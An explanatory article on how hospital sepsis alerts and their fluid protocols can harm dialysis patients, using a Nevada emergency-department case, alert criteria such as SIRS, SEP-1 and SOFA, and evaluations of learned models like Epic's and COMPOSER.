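# Sepsis alerts that lead to harmful treatment: dialysis patients, fluid protocols and clinician override

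## A sepsis alert, a dialysis patient and an order for fluids

Many hospitals run software that scans patients' electronic records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and sends staff a sepsis alert when a patient may have it. The alert often starts a protocol of blood tests, antibiotics and, for a patient with low blood pressure, a large, fast infusion of fluid into a vein. Even when the alert is correct, the fluid can be the wrong treatment for a patient whose kidneys have failed and who depends on dialysis, the artificial cleaning of the blood. The patient cannot get rid of the fluid as urine, and some of it may end up in the lungs.

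### The Henderson case

*AI enters the exam room* (Schellmann, 2026), a February article in Scientific American, describes one such case. A few years before it was published, Adam Hart, who has worked for 14 years as a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping out in the emergency department. He was listening to the ambulance report on a new arrival, an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, when the hospital's electronic system flagged her for possible sepsis. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told him to put the woman in a room at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

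Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that the usual volume of fluid could be too much for her and end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume. Current guidelines recommend norepinephrine over dopamine for septic shock.

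The account comes from Hart. Schellmann quotes neither the charge nurse nor the physician, and a hospital spokesperson declined to discuss the case, saying only that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its staff. The article does not name the software or its developer, or make clear what kind of alert it produced. The term "artificial-intelligence system" could cover a rule-based alert, which fires when measurements cross thresholds people set in advance, or a learned alert, which fires when a statistical model trained on past patients estimates a risk above a cut-off.

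The article also does not say whether the woman had an infection, when she had last had dialysis, whether her record mentioned dialysis, or how she fared afterwards. It reports no injury. Hart believed the fluid could have caused a life-threatening complication. His worry was reasonable, but nobody can now check it against her chart.

A less careful retelling on the website Nurse.org, *AI Told a Nurse to Load a Dialysis Patient with Fluids*, contains no new reporting and presents as fact Hart's belief that the patient avoided a fatal complication. Its title also attributes the instruction about fluids to AI. In Schellmann's version, the software flagged the patient for sepsis, and a person applying a protocol gave the instruction.

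The case also appears in the public AI Incident Database as *Incident 1374* (2026). The entry adds no evidence, since its only source is Schellmann's article. The editor had no date for the event itself and used the article's publication date, February 17, 2026, so a count of incidents by year will put the case in the wrong year. The entry lists patients among the parties harmed, although its notes call the event a "near-harm episode".

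### Sepsis, and why hospitals hurry

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The 2016 consensus definition, Sepsis-3, describes it as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a "dysregulated host response to infection", and the 2024 edition of *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* uses the same words. According to the CDC page *About Sepsis*, at least 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in the hospital or leave it for hospice care. One in three adults who die in a US hospital had sepsis during that stay.

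Without fast treatment, the organs fail. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) therefore treat sepsis as an emergency and recommend starting resuscitation immediately. For septic shock, in which the circulation fails, they recommend giving antibiotics ideally within an hour.

According to *Sepsis Definitions*, Sepsis-3 acknowledged that no simple sign, scan or laboratory value uniquely identifies a septic patient. Clinicians go by fever, a racing heart, low blood pressure, confusion and shortness of breath, all of which have many other causes. A busy emergency department will miss some cases and reach others late, and the software is meant to prevent this.

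Sepsis makes blood vessels widen and leak, so blood pressure drops and the organs receive too little blood. Doctors run salt solution quickly into a vein to refill the vessels. The SCCM guidelines suggest at least 30 milliliters per kilogram of body weight within three hours, or 2.1 liters for a person weighing 70 kilograms, though they rate the evidence as low in certainty. Doctors can also give a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the vessels, but the guidelines ordinarily put fluid first. The Sepsis-3 definition of septic shock follows the same order, requiring that the patient still need a vasopressor "despite adequate fluid resuscitation". It does not specify what counts as adequate for someone who cannot pass urine.

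### Kidneys, dialysis and the catheter

Healthy kidneys filter the blood and remove surplus water, salt and waste as urine. When they fail permanently, dialysis takes over part of this work. In hemodialysis, the more common form in the United States, a machine draws blood from the patient, filters it and returns it, typically in three sessions a week of about four hours each. Peritoneal dialysis uses the lining of the abdomen as the filter. Between hemodialysis sessions, most of what the patient drinks stays in the body, so many dialysis patients have to limit how much they drink. Two liters of fluid given in an afternoon may stay in the body until the next session. The heart has to pump the added volume, and if it cannot keep up, fluid backs up into the lungs.

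Dialysis patients differ in how much fluid they can tolerate. Some still pass a fair amount of urine, and a patient who has just finished a session has more room for fluid than one who is due for the next. A nurse can tell from a catheter on the chest that a patient is on dialysis, but not how much fluid the patient is carrying.

The dialysis machine needs access to a vessel with a strong flow of blood, which doctors usually provide in one of two ways. A surgeon can create a fistula by joining an artery to a vein in the arm. Over weeks or months the vein enlarges and toughens, and staff put needles into it at each session. Between sessions, the fistula is entirely under the skin. A dialysis catheter is a plastic tube that passes through the skin into a large central vein and stays there. Doctors use one when dialysis has to start before a fistula is ready, or when the patient's vessels cannot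 support a fistula. Catheters cause more bloodstream infections than fistulas do because the tube gives bacteria a constant route from the skin into the blood.

CDC's *Sepsis in Outpatient Dialysis Centers*, a fact sheet for clinicians, estimates that about 13 percent of people on long-term hemodialysis develop sepsis each year and lists it among their leading causes of death. It tells staff to look for redness, swelling or discharge at the catheter or fistula site. If they suspect sepsis, they are to take blood cultures, give antibiotics promptly, call the patient's kidney specialist and transfer the patient to a hospital. The instructions also include "other therapies appropriate for the patient" but don't specify a volume of fluid.

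The tube that Hart saw was a reason to hold back the standard infusion, but also a reason to think the sepsis alert might be correct.

### Decision support and contraindications

Sepsis alerts are a type of clinical decision support, software that uses a patient's data to give a clinician something to act on, such as a warning, a risk score or a suggested order. In principle, the clinician remains free to disagree.

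SAS, the analytics company that supplied the software, describes one large example in *Using analytics to prevent deadly infections*: the sepsis program at the hospital chain Dignity Health. The program covered 34 hospitals and about 120,000 patients a month, about 7,500 of whom had potential sepsis. It sent an alarm to the nurse or physician when the indicators in a patient's record passed a certain level. Fierce Healthcare's *Dignity Health fights sepsis with natural language processing, targeted alerts* reported that Joseph Colorafi, Dignity Health's chief medical information officer, presented it as decision support that runs on top of the hospital record. Neither Schellmann nor the incident database connects the Henderson flag with this program, so it is only an example here. But it shows how hard it is to tell from outside what kind of alert a hospital has. SAS writes of language processing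 and a "rules engine", while Brown, in *Using Analytics to Combat Sepsis*, describes the same product's detection algorithm as "statistical".

The case also requires the concept of a contraindication, a fact about a patient that makes a normally good treatment harmful. An absolute contraindication rules out the treatment. For example, a patient who has had a life-threatening allergic reaction to penicillin should not get it for a sore throat. A relative contraindication calls for caution, a smaller dose or closer monitoring. For example, a doctor may lower the dose of a drug that the kidneys normally clear if the patient's kidneys work poorly.

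Dialysis seems to be a relative contraindication to a fluid bolus, since a dialysis patient whose circulation is collapsing may still need some fluid. The hard questions are how much to give, how fast, and who will monitor her breathing. The SCCM guidelines allow for this. They recommend that clinicians consider the individual patient when choosing the initial volume and reassess often, because both too little and too much fluid are harmful.

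### Detection errors and treatment errors

If the woman in Henderson had no infection, the alert was a detection error, because the software flagged sepsis in a patient who didn't have it. Dialysis patients have low blood pressure for many other reasons, such as a session that removed too much fluid, heart failure, or blood pressure pills.

Suppose instead that bacteria from the catheter had entered her blood. Then the alert was right, and she needed antibiotics urgently. The mistake was to order a standard volume of fluid for a patient who could not excrete it. In a treatment error like this, the patient may well have sepsis, but the standard treatment is unsuitable for her.

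The published account does not establish which of these two readings is right, but the catheter makes the second at least a serious possibility. The popular version of the story, in which a nurse corrected a machine's mistake, omits that possibility. Hart objected to the fluids but, as far as the article reports, never disputed that the woman had sepsis, so his objection and the software's flag could both have been correct.

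The distinction matters because the two errors need different fixes. On the CDC estimate, about 130 of every 1,000 people on long-term hemodialysis will develop sepsis within a year. A perfect alert would fire for all 130 and for nobody else. But if the protocol behind it has no step to check for dialysis, every one of the 130 who arrives with low blood pressure would still be due to receive the full volume of fluid. A perfect alert may even expose more of them to the standard infusion than a weaker alert would, because it catches cases the weaker one would miss.

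The usual way of testing an alert will not reveal the problem either. Brown reports that Dignity Health ran its software silently for three months before switching the program on, and compared the alerts with patients' discharge diagnoses, with a manual chart review as a further check. An alert counted as a true positive if the patient's chart carried a code for severe sepsis. This is a sensible test of detection, but a dialysis patient who had sepsis, triggered the alert, received two liters of fluid and ended up on a ventilator would count as a success.

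Incident classification can go wrong at the same point. In the AI Incident Database, the Henderson case has an automatic label, "lack of capability or robustness", with the AI as the cause. If the woman was septic, the alert worked as its builders intended, and improving the detector would be the wrong way to prevent a repeat.

The alert could also have been wrong about sepsis in a patient who still needed some fluid. If a dialysis session had left the woman short of fluid, a modest infusion might have helped her. Scientific American's claim that the evidence at the bedside demanded the "exact opposite" of the protocol goes further than the known facts support. Hart had good grounds to stop a routine bolus, but only an examination of the patient's circulation could have shown whether she needed any fluid at all.

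### From record to bedside

Information about a patient's kidneys can change her treatment at several points before she receives any fluid, starting with her medical record. If the hospital's system had no usable record of the woman's dialysis, perhaps because she was new to the hospital or because the information was in a scanned letter, no software could have taken it into account. The alert appeared while Hart was still hearing the ambulance report, so the program may have had very little information about her.

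The next question is which measurements the alert uses and whether kidney failure distorts them. After that comes the protocol, the list of steps that a hospital attaches to suspected sepsis. In Henderson the fluids came from the protocol, since Schellmann does not report that the software itself proposed any.

Someone must then turn the protocol into an order. Hospitals commonly give this job to a physician or another prescriber. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), a set of instructions for ward nurses, tells the nurse who receives an alert to notify the provider and ask for direction. Nurses do not always do this promptly. Shields's *System-Wide Evaluation of a Sepsis Bio-Surveillance Alert Application* examined a system of 34 hospitals in Arizona, Nevada and California where nurses were supposed to pass an alert on within 60 minutes. The share who did so ranged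 from 19 percent at one hospital to 81 percent at another. In Hart's account, the charge nurse called for fluids before any physician was involved, and the article does not say whether a standing order allowed it.

Hart saw the catheter because he examined the woman before starting the infusion, and the treatment changed because a physician happened to be within earshot.

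## How sepsis alerts detect risk, and why kidney failure misleads them

When a patient has just arrived by ambulance, a sepsis alert may be based on only one set of vital signs and some laboratory results from an earlier visit. A typical rule-based alert includes a limit for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. A dialysis patient exceeds that limit on almost any day, sick or well.

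### The steps of a rule-based alert

Many rule-based alerts begin by counting the SIRS criteria, four signs of the "systemic inflammatory response syndrome", the body's general reaction to infection, injury and other stress. HIIN (2018), a guide from a US hospital-improvement network, gives the usual limits:

- a temperature below 36 °C or above 38 °C
- a heart rate above 90 beats a minute
- more than 20 breaths a minute, or a low level of carbon dioxide in the blood
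- a white blood cell count below 4,000 or above 12,000 per microliter, or more than 10 percent immature cells

A patient with two or more of these meets the SIRS threshold, which is easy to meet. Someone in pain who has hurried in from the parking lot may well have a heart rate of 95 and a breathing rate of 22.

Alerts therefore usually look for further evidence, such as suspected infection or organ dysfunction. Software cannot observe an infection directly, so it may take an order for blood cultures or antibiotics as a sign that a clinician suspects one. *Sepsis Core Measure Requirements* summarizes SEP-1, the Medicare measure that scores hospitals on their treatment of sepsis. Any one of several limits is enough to indicate organ dysfunction under SEP-1, including a systolic blood pressure below 90, a creatinine above 2.0 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL), a urine output below 0.5 milliliters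 per kilogram per hour for two hours, a platelet count below 100,000 and a lactate above 2. SEP-1 also sets the fever limit slightly higher, at 38.3 °C.

*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) describes an alert of this type at Penn State's hospital in Hershey, Pennsylvania. The software screened patients continuously for SIRS criteria, severe sepsis and septic shock. A warning appeared each time a clinician opened the chart of an adult who met the criteria. The clinician could dismiss it or record a reason for not treating, such as a suspected non-infectious cause, recent surgery or a plan for comfort care. The article does not mention an option to record that a laboratory value is always abnormal in that patient.

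The hospital surveyed 673 trainee physicians about the alert in March 2022, and 92 responded. Of the 67 who found the alert or its companion ordering tool unhelpful, 50 complained that the alert fired for patients who did not have sepsis. This is weak evidence of how often the alert was wrong, because few trainees responded and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so.

A more elaborate rule uses the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which gives zero to four points to each of six systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. In the table from MSD Manuals' *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, for example, a platelet count under 150,000 scores one point and a count under 20,000 scores four. For the kidneys, a creatinine below 1.2 scores zero, and the points rise with creatinine to four for a value above 5.0. Very low urine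 output can also score three or four points.

*External validity of Adult Sepsis Event's simplified eSOFA criteria* explains that Sepsis-3 identifies sepsis by an acute rise of two or more points in the SOFA score of a patient with an infection, rather than by a high score alone. Measuring a rise requires an earlier score, which hospitals often lack, so researchers commonly assume it was zero. *The incidence and outcome of AKI in patients with sepsis*, a study of three Dutch hospitals, made this assumption for everyone who came to the emergency department, but it excluded patients on long-term dialysis. An alert that makes the same assumption but includes these patients will count their long-standing kidney failure as an acute rise.

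### A creatinine of 7

In a hypothetical case, a woman on hemodialysis comes to the emergency department with a cough. Her creatinine is usually 7 mg/dL before a session, compared with around 1 in a healthy adult. Her temperature and white cell count are normal, but her heart rate is 96 and she takes 22 breaths a minute, so she meets two SIRS criteria. The physician suspects a chest infection and orders blood cultures. Her blood pressure is 118/62, her lactate, platelets and bilirubin are normal, and her creatinine is her usual 7.

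| Rule | Baseline assumed to be 1 mg/dL | Her own baseline of 7 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine above 2.0 as a sign of new organ dysfunction | Met | Not met: the value is chronic |
| Rise in SOFA kidney points | From 0 to 4: a rise of 4 | From 4 to 4: no rise |
| Creatinine at least double the baseline | 7 times the baseline: met | Equal to the baseline: not met |

With the assumed baseline, her kidney score alone is twice the rise that Sepsis-3 requires, so the alert classifies her cough as sepsis with organ failure. Compared with her own baseline, she has a suspected infection and no sign of new organ damage. She may still need antibiotics and a chest X-ray, but there is much less reason to treat her as an emergency.

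Urine output creates the same problem. The SEP-1 limit for a person weighing 70 kilograms is 70 milliliters over two hours, and many dialysis patients produce no urine. If a hospital corrects only the creatinine rule, these patients' low urine output can still trigger a false alert.

Even a complete correction for kidney failure would not prevent every alert in dialysis patients. If the woman's systolic pressure were 84, the alert would fire with either baseline, because low blood pressure is one of the criteria. The patient in Henderson had dangerously low blood pressure, so a rule of this kind could have flagged her even if it had accounted for her kidney failure correctly.

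The correction also removes one way for the software to detect that a dialysis patient is seriously ill. Someone with healthy kidneys can reach the two-point SOFA rise through worsening kidney function alone. A dialysis patient who already has four kidney points cannot gain any more there, so the rise has to come from the other five systems. A correction meant to prevent false alerts can therefore delay a real one, unless the software gives more weight to other signs.

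SIRS can miss such patients too. In *Sepsis in hemodialysis patients*, Abou Dagher, Harmouche and colleagues (2015) looked back at 90 hemodialysis patients whom one university hospital had discharged with a diagnosis of sepsis, septic shock or bacteria in the blood. On arrival, 27 of them (30 percent) met fewer than two SIRS criteria. Seven of those 27 (26 percent) died in the hospital, as did 17 of the other 63 (27 percent). Their average heart rate was 86 and their average temperature 37.4 °C, both below the SIRS limits.

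The study was small and had no comparison group with healthy kidneys, so it cannot show that SIRS performs worse in dialysis patients. It does show that normal vital signs do not reliably rule out sepsis in these patients, since a strict two-criteria rule would have missed more than a quarter of them when they came in. Their creatinine averaged 5.4, so a badly set creatinine limit would have made nearly all of them appear to have new kidney damage.

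### How SEP-1, CDC and the new SOFA treat the problem

Official definitions have ways to account for long-standing kidney failure. The difficulty came up in August 2015, shortly before hospitals had to start reporting SEP-1, when a participant in a question session asked the Quality Reporting Center (2015), a Medicare contractor, how to classify a renal patient whose creatinine was normally 2.5.

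SEP-1 reviewers read the chart after discharge, and they can set aside an abnormal value if a physician, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant has written that it is normal for the patient or comes from a chronic condition. Earlier editions of the manual also told reviewers to ignore creatinine in patients with end-stage kidney disease who were on dialysis. Quality Reporting Center's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2025) explained that, for patients discharged that year, reviewers must count a value if the same note calls it chronic and also says that it may come from an acute illness. A physician who writes "chronic, possibly acute on chronic" can therefore cause the creatinine to be counted.

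CDC's Adult Sepsis Event is a definition for counting sepsis cases across hospitals. It requires organ dysfunction and signs of a serious infection, normally a blood culture and at least four days of new antibiotics. The kidney criterion uses relative change, requiring creatinine to double or the estimated filtration rate to fall by half. It does not apply to patients with end-stage kidney disease.

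That exclusion matters because of how the CDC definition sets a patient's baseline. *Measurement of Sepsis in a National Cohort Using Three Different Methods* (Wayne, Molling and colleagues, 2021) explains that the baseline is the best value during the hospital stay, which for creatinine is the lowest. This works tolerably for someone with stable, moderately weak kidneys, whose creatinine hardly moves and so doesn't double. In a dialysis patient, creatinine falls sharply during each session and climbs again afterwards. If a session lowers it by 55 percent, from 7 to 3.15, and it returns to 7 two days later, it has more than doubled from the baseline with no change in the patient's kidneys.

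The 2025 revision of SOFA takes a third approach. In *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, Ranzani and colleagues give the full four kidney points to anyone receiving dialysis, including long-term dialysis. This accurately describes how badly the kidneys work, but again, it is a sign of sepsis only when compared with the patient's usual score. A long-term dialysis patient who has four points today also had four last month, so her score has not risen. If the software assumes she started from zero, it will always mistake her long-standing kidney failure for a new four-point rise, whatever her creatinine is after a session.

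All these solutions work better for counting cases or judging care afterwards than for software at the bedside. When an alert runs in the first minutes of a visit, the physician has not yet written the note that would mark a value as chronic, the hospital has not assigned the visit's diagnosis codes, and the best creatinine of the stay is not yet known. *Application Prospect of the SOFA Score and Related Modification Research Progress* points out that the CDC did not design its definition to guide the treatment of individual patients.

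An alert could instead use codes and results from earlier visits, if it can find them. If it has no exception for kidney failure, a dialysis patient always meets the organ-dysfunction requirement. The alert then puts her in the severe category whenever she meets any two SIRS criteria and infection is suspected, whereas a patient with healthy kidneys would also need evidence of new organ damage. This follows directly from the criteria, but the number of hospitals running alerts with this fault is unknown, partly because few publish their rules.

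*Care of the chronic dialysis patient in the intensive care unit* (Yaxley, Lesser and Campbell, 2025) calls SOFA and similar scores "generally reliable" in people with end-stage kidney failure, referring to how well they predict patients' outcomes. If every dialysis patient in a unit carries the same four extra points, the sickest still rank highest and the score can still predict deaths, but those points can push a patient who is not septic over a fixed threshold. Yaxley and colleagues also warn that intensive care units tend to admit the healthier dialysis patients, which may make the results look better than they should.

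### How a learned alert arrives at a score

To build a learned alert, developers choose the inputs, which typically include age, vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and medications. They also choose a label, which is a rule for which past patients count as having had sepsis and from what time. The label may be based on diagnosis codes, treatment or a clinical definition such as Sepsis-3. The fitting procedure then searches for the weights that best separate the labeled cases from the rest.

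In logistic regression, one of the simplest such models, the risk is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

where each x is an input, each b is the weight that the model has learned for it, and p is the estimated probability of sepsis. The software recalculates p as new data arrive. When p passes a cut-off, the hospital's system sends the alert. A low cut-off catches more cases and produces more false alarms.

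Such a model can overstate a dialysis patient's risk, just as an explicit creatinine rule can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each additional milligram per deciliter of creatinine adds 0.25 to the sum in the exponent. A patient whose risk is 3 percent at a creatinine of 1 would then have a risk of about 12 percent at a creatinine of 7, all else equal. If the hospital's cut-off is 10 percent, a dialysis patient with that creatinine level would trigger an alert on an ordinary day.

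The higher score may be correct, because dialysis patients get sepsis far more often than other people and a well-calibrated model should reflect that. But while chronic kidney failure helps identify who is at risk, it is little help in predicting when they will get sepsis. CDC's figure of about 13 percent a year works out to an average daily risk of roughly 0.04 percent. The risk is much higher on a day when a patient feels ill enough to come to the hospital, but something other than her kidney failure must account for the increase. A model that uses changes from the patient's own past results can detect this increase better than one that uses only the latest values.

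Large intensive care data sets may include enough dialysis patients for a model to learn from. Yaxley and colleagues estimate that long-term dialysis patients make up about 5 percent of intensive care admissions in the United States and Europe, so 100,000 such admissions would include about 5,000 of them. A model has few or no dialysis patients to learn from if its data set is small or if researchers have removed these patients, as the Dutch group did. It will then treat a creatinine of 7 as it would in the patients it was trained on, most of whom reached that value because their kidneys had just failed.

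Labels can also introduce errors. A physician who sees a fever and a dialysis catheter may order cultures and antibiotics sooner than she would for another patient, and a label based on those orders could count the patient as septic when she was only being cautious. Labels based on billing codes partly reflect the habits of the people who assign the codes. The CDC definition could instead miss sepsis in dialysis patients, because it removes one of the ways they can be labeled positive. These effects are plausible, but their size in a working alert has not been measured.

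The evidence on blood pressure is stronger. Pressure often falls during dialysis because the machine removes fluid faster than the body can move it from the tissues into the blood. According to Yaxley and colleagues, the fall is typically mild, but a severe one can signal sepsis or a heart attack. The same reading can therefore come from a routine session or a life-threatening infection.

Physicians confuse sepsis with the effects of dialysis in both directions. Abou Dagher and colleagues observe that when a patient arrives straight from dialysis with weakness and low blood pressure, emergency physicians usually attribute this to a lack of fluid and may overlook sepsis. A model might instead classify a harmless dip in pressure as sepsis. It could distinguish the two more easily if it had data on when the last session ended, how much fluid the machine removed and what the patient's pressure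 usually is. Outpatient dialysis centers often keep this information in their own records, and the hospital may never receive it. Yaxley and colleagues add that most long-term dialysis patients normally have high blood pressure, so even a normal-looking reading could be a large drop.

For most of these effects, nobody has published the test that would settle the matter, which is to report a working alert's sensitivity and false-alarm rate separately for dialysis patients. The best-known evaluations give their main results for all patients together. In a 2023 comparison of nine hospitals in one health system, Lyons and colleagues found that a widely used model, the Epic Sepsis Model, performed worse at hospitals whose patients had more sepsis, cancer and other illnesses. This suggests that complicated patients are harder to score, but the study compares hospitals and does not isolate kidney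 disease.

### Positive predictive value

Clinicians usually ask one thing of an alert, which is how likely it is to be right. The answer is its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have sepsis:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alert flags. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag, and prevalence is the share of all patients who have sepsis.

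*Application Prospect of the SOFA Score* cites an analysis of 942,360 hospitalized American adults, of whom about 6.1 percent met criteria for sepsis. Among 1,000 such patients, an alert with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 85 percent would flag 49 of the 61 who have sepsis and 141 of the 939 who do not. Its PPV would be 49 out of 190, or 26 percent, so about three in four alerts would be false despite the respectable sensitivity and specificity. In a ward where only 2 percent of patients have sepsis, about one in ten alerts would be correct.

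Dialysis can raise or lower the PPV. If 12 percent of the dialysis patients who come to a hospital have sepsis, the PPV would rise to 42 percent at the same sensitivity and specificity, because there are more true cases to find. But if mishandling creatinine cuts the specificity among these patients to 50 percent, the PPV would drop to 18 percent. The hospital's overall PPV would barely change, since dialysis patients make up a small part of the total, so the hospital would have to calculate their PPV separately to see the drop.

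### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known test of a learned alert examined a model from Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems. Epic built the first version, a logistic regression, using about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before any outside group published a full evaluation of it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. About 7 percent of the stays involved sepsis. To measure how well the model separated the two groups, they used the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen septic patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis. Random guessing would score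 0.5 and a perfect model 1. They found a value of 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

At Michigan's cut-off, the model flagged 18 percent of all patients but missed 67 percent of those with sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 12 percent had sepsis. It also added little to what clinicians were already doing. Among the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics.

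Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then examined how much of the model's modest success depended on what clinicians already suspected. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, they analyzed 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The area under the curve was 0.62 when they used scores from any time before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they used only scores from before staff had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a blood culture or giving antibiotics. The most likely explanation is that the model relied on signs of the clinicians' own suspicion, in which case its alerts would flag patients whom clinicians had already begun to test or treat for sepsis.

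Both studies come from one hospital and describe the first version. A poor predictor can still be of some use. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomized trial of the Epic model in a Cleveland emergency department, where staff saw the alerts for half of the 598 patients. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The alerts went to a pharmacist as well as the physician, so part of the gain may have come from the pharmacist's help.

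Epic overhauled the model in 2022. It changed the definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients before using it. The Michigan figures therefore don't describe the current product's performance. Local training also makes the new version harder for outsiders to evaluate, because two hospitals may be running models with different weights. The new version could help dialysis patients at a hospital that treats many of them and do nothing for them at one that sees few. A good overall result at one hospital is weak evidence about how well the model works for dialysis patients, there or elsewhere, unless the evaluators report those patients separately.

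### COMPOSER and the option to abstain

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents COMPOSER, a model from the University of California San Diego. COMPOSER is a neural network, which combines its inputs through several layers of calculation. Before it reports a patient's risk, it checks whether the patient resembles any in its training data.

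The network condenses the patient's data into a short list of numbers. It compares this list with stored examples of septic and non-septic patients from the training data, and calculates how unusual the patient would be in each group. If she is too unusual for both, the software labels the case indeterminate and issues no prediction. This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques that use past cases to decide when a new one falls outside what a model can handle.

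The safeguard gives dialysis patients limited protection. It should detect a patient whose combination of values never occurred in the training data. But if that data included many dialysis patients, the model will score a new one as usual, even if it scores that group poorly. When the model abstains, a nurse who gets no alert may assume the patient is at low risk, when the software may instead have lacked the data to estimate the risk. The check also doesn't assess whether the patient can safely receive fluid.

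UC San Diego switched COMPOSER on in two emergency departments in December 2022, and its alerts went to nurses. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 6,217 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before the switch and the five months after it. Deaths in the hospital were 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative reduction of 17 percent. Compliance with the sepsis bundle, the set of timed treatment steps, rose by 5 points.

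This is better evidence than a count of correct predictions, because it concerns what happened to patients. But the hospital did not randomize anyone. The earlier months included several waves of COVID-19, and the later period covered a single winter and early spring. Staff may have improved for reasons unrelated to the software. The alert could also have led them to recognize milder cases of sepsis, which would lower the death rate among diagnosed patients even if no patient's chance of survival had changed. The statistical model used to estimate what would have happened without COMPOSER accounts for existing trends, but not for another change that arrived at the same time.

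An average benefit also does not prove that every group benefited. If more patients received the full bundle, most could have gained while a few who tolerate fluid poorly did worse. With 6,217 patients and a confidence interval that almost reaches zero, the study had little power to detect harm in a small subgroup.

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system for early sepsis prediction*, by Shashikumar and colleagues, describes a 2025 successor to COMPOSER that uses a large language model when COMPOSER's own score is uncertain. The language model searches clinicians' notes for symptoms and for other conditions that could explain the findings. In a test on 2,500 patient encounters, the system had a sensitivity of 72 percent and a PPV of 53 percent, and a trial run on live data gave similar results. When the team reviewed the false alarms by hand, they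 found that 62 percent of those patients had a bacterial infection and so still needed attention.

Notes are also likely to mention details such as "missed dialysis on Tuesday." A system that reads them could in principle distinguish a chronically high creatinine from a new rise, but the published result does not show whether this system does.

### Other patients whose normal values look like sepsis

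Kidney failure is one of several conditions that make fixed limits unreliable. Leukemia can push the white cell count far above 12,000, and chemotherapy can push it below 4,000, so a patient with leukemia or on chemotherapy may meet that SIRS criterion for weeks without an infection. Both can also lower the platelet count enough to suggest organ dysfunction. Yet these patients have weak defenses against infection, so a hospital that silences their alerts runs a serious risk of missing sepsis.

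Pregnancy raises the heart rate and white cell count and lowers blood pressure, which makes false alerts more likely. It also normally lowers creatinine, so a value of 1.1 may reflect a kidney injury but still add no SOFA points. CDC's *Get Ahead of Sepsis 2026 Partner Presentation* (2026) lists maternal sepsis and dialysis among CDC's newest areas of work, and reports that the agency has completed a review of how outpatient dialysis clinics recognize sepsis and where they fall short.

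Some patients with heart failure have an implanted pump that moves blood in a nearly continuous stream. A nurse may not be able to feel their pulse, and an automatic cuff can give a false blood pressure reading or none. Most also take warfarin to prevent clots, which keeps their INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, above the SEP-1 limit of 1.5. An alert that applies the standard list would flag this intended effect of the drug as a sign of organ failure.

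## How an alert becomes an order for fluids

A patient receives fluid after a sepsis alert only if someone reads and accepts the alert, a prescriber orders the fluid, and a nurse hangs the bag. Hospitals have worked for years to speed up these steps, but each shortcut can also remove a chance for someone to notice a dialysis catheter.

### From the message to the team

Munson Healthcare's *Sepsis Advisor Summary for Providers* (2023), a one-page guide for clinicians at a hospital group in northern Michigan, describes one process that leads from an alert to an order. Clinicians learn of a possible sepsis case from a nurse's screening, an alert to the nurse, or an alert that appears when a prescriber opens the chart. The prescriber can then launch the Sepsis Advisor, a series of screens that leads from a review of the patient to a signed list of orders. Clinical staff then carry out the orders.

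The software places a few orders by itself. If a flagged patient has no blood count, metabolic panel or lactate on file, it orders them. A metabolic panel includes creatinine, so a dialysis patient flagged only for a fast pulse and rapid breathing will soon have a high creatinine in her record. The software checks new results as they arrive, so unless its rules allow for chronic kidney failure, the high creatinine can trigger a more serious alert. Munson does not explain in the guide how the software's rules treat such patients.

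Other hospitals send the message to more people at once. In SCREEN, a large Saudi trial of sepsis alerts, it went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, required both the bedside nurse and a physician to acknowledge it in the record system. An alert like this is hard to overlook. It also reaches the charge nurse, and in Henderson it was the charge nurse who insisted on the fluids.

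Some hospitals go further and call a "code sepsis", which summons a team to the bedside as a "code blue" does for a cardiac arrest. In a "sepsis huddle", a smaller version, the people already caring for the patient meet briefly to agree on a plan. SCCM's *2026 SSC Adult Guidelines Updates*, a summary of the current Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines, encourages hospitals to use protocols of this kind. A code sepsis could help a dialysis patient by bringing a prescriber to the bedside within minutes, which Hart got only by luck. It could also hurt, because the team arrives expecting sepsis, with a list of things to do, and may not ask about the kidneys and heart unless someone is assigned to.

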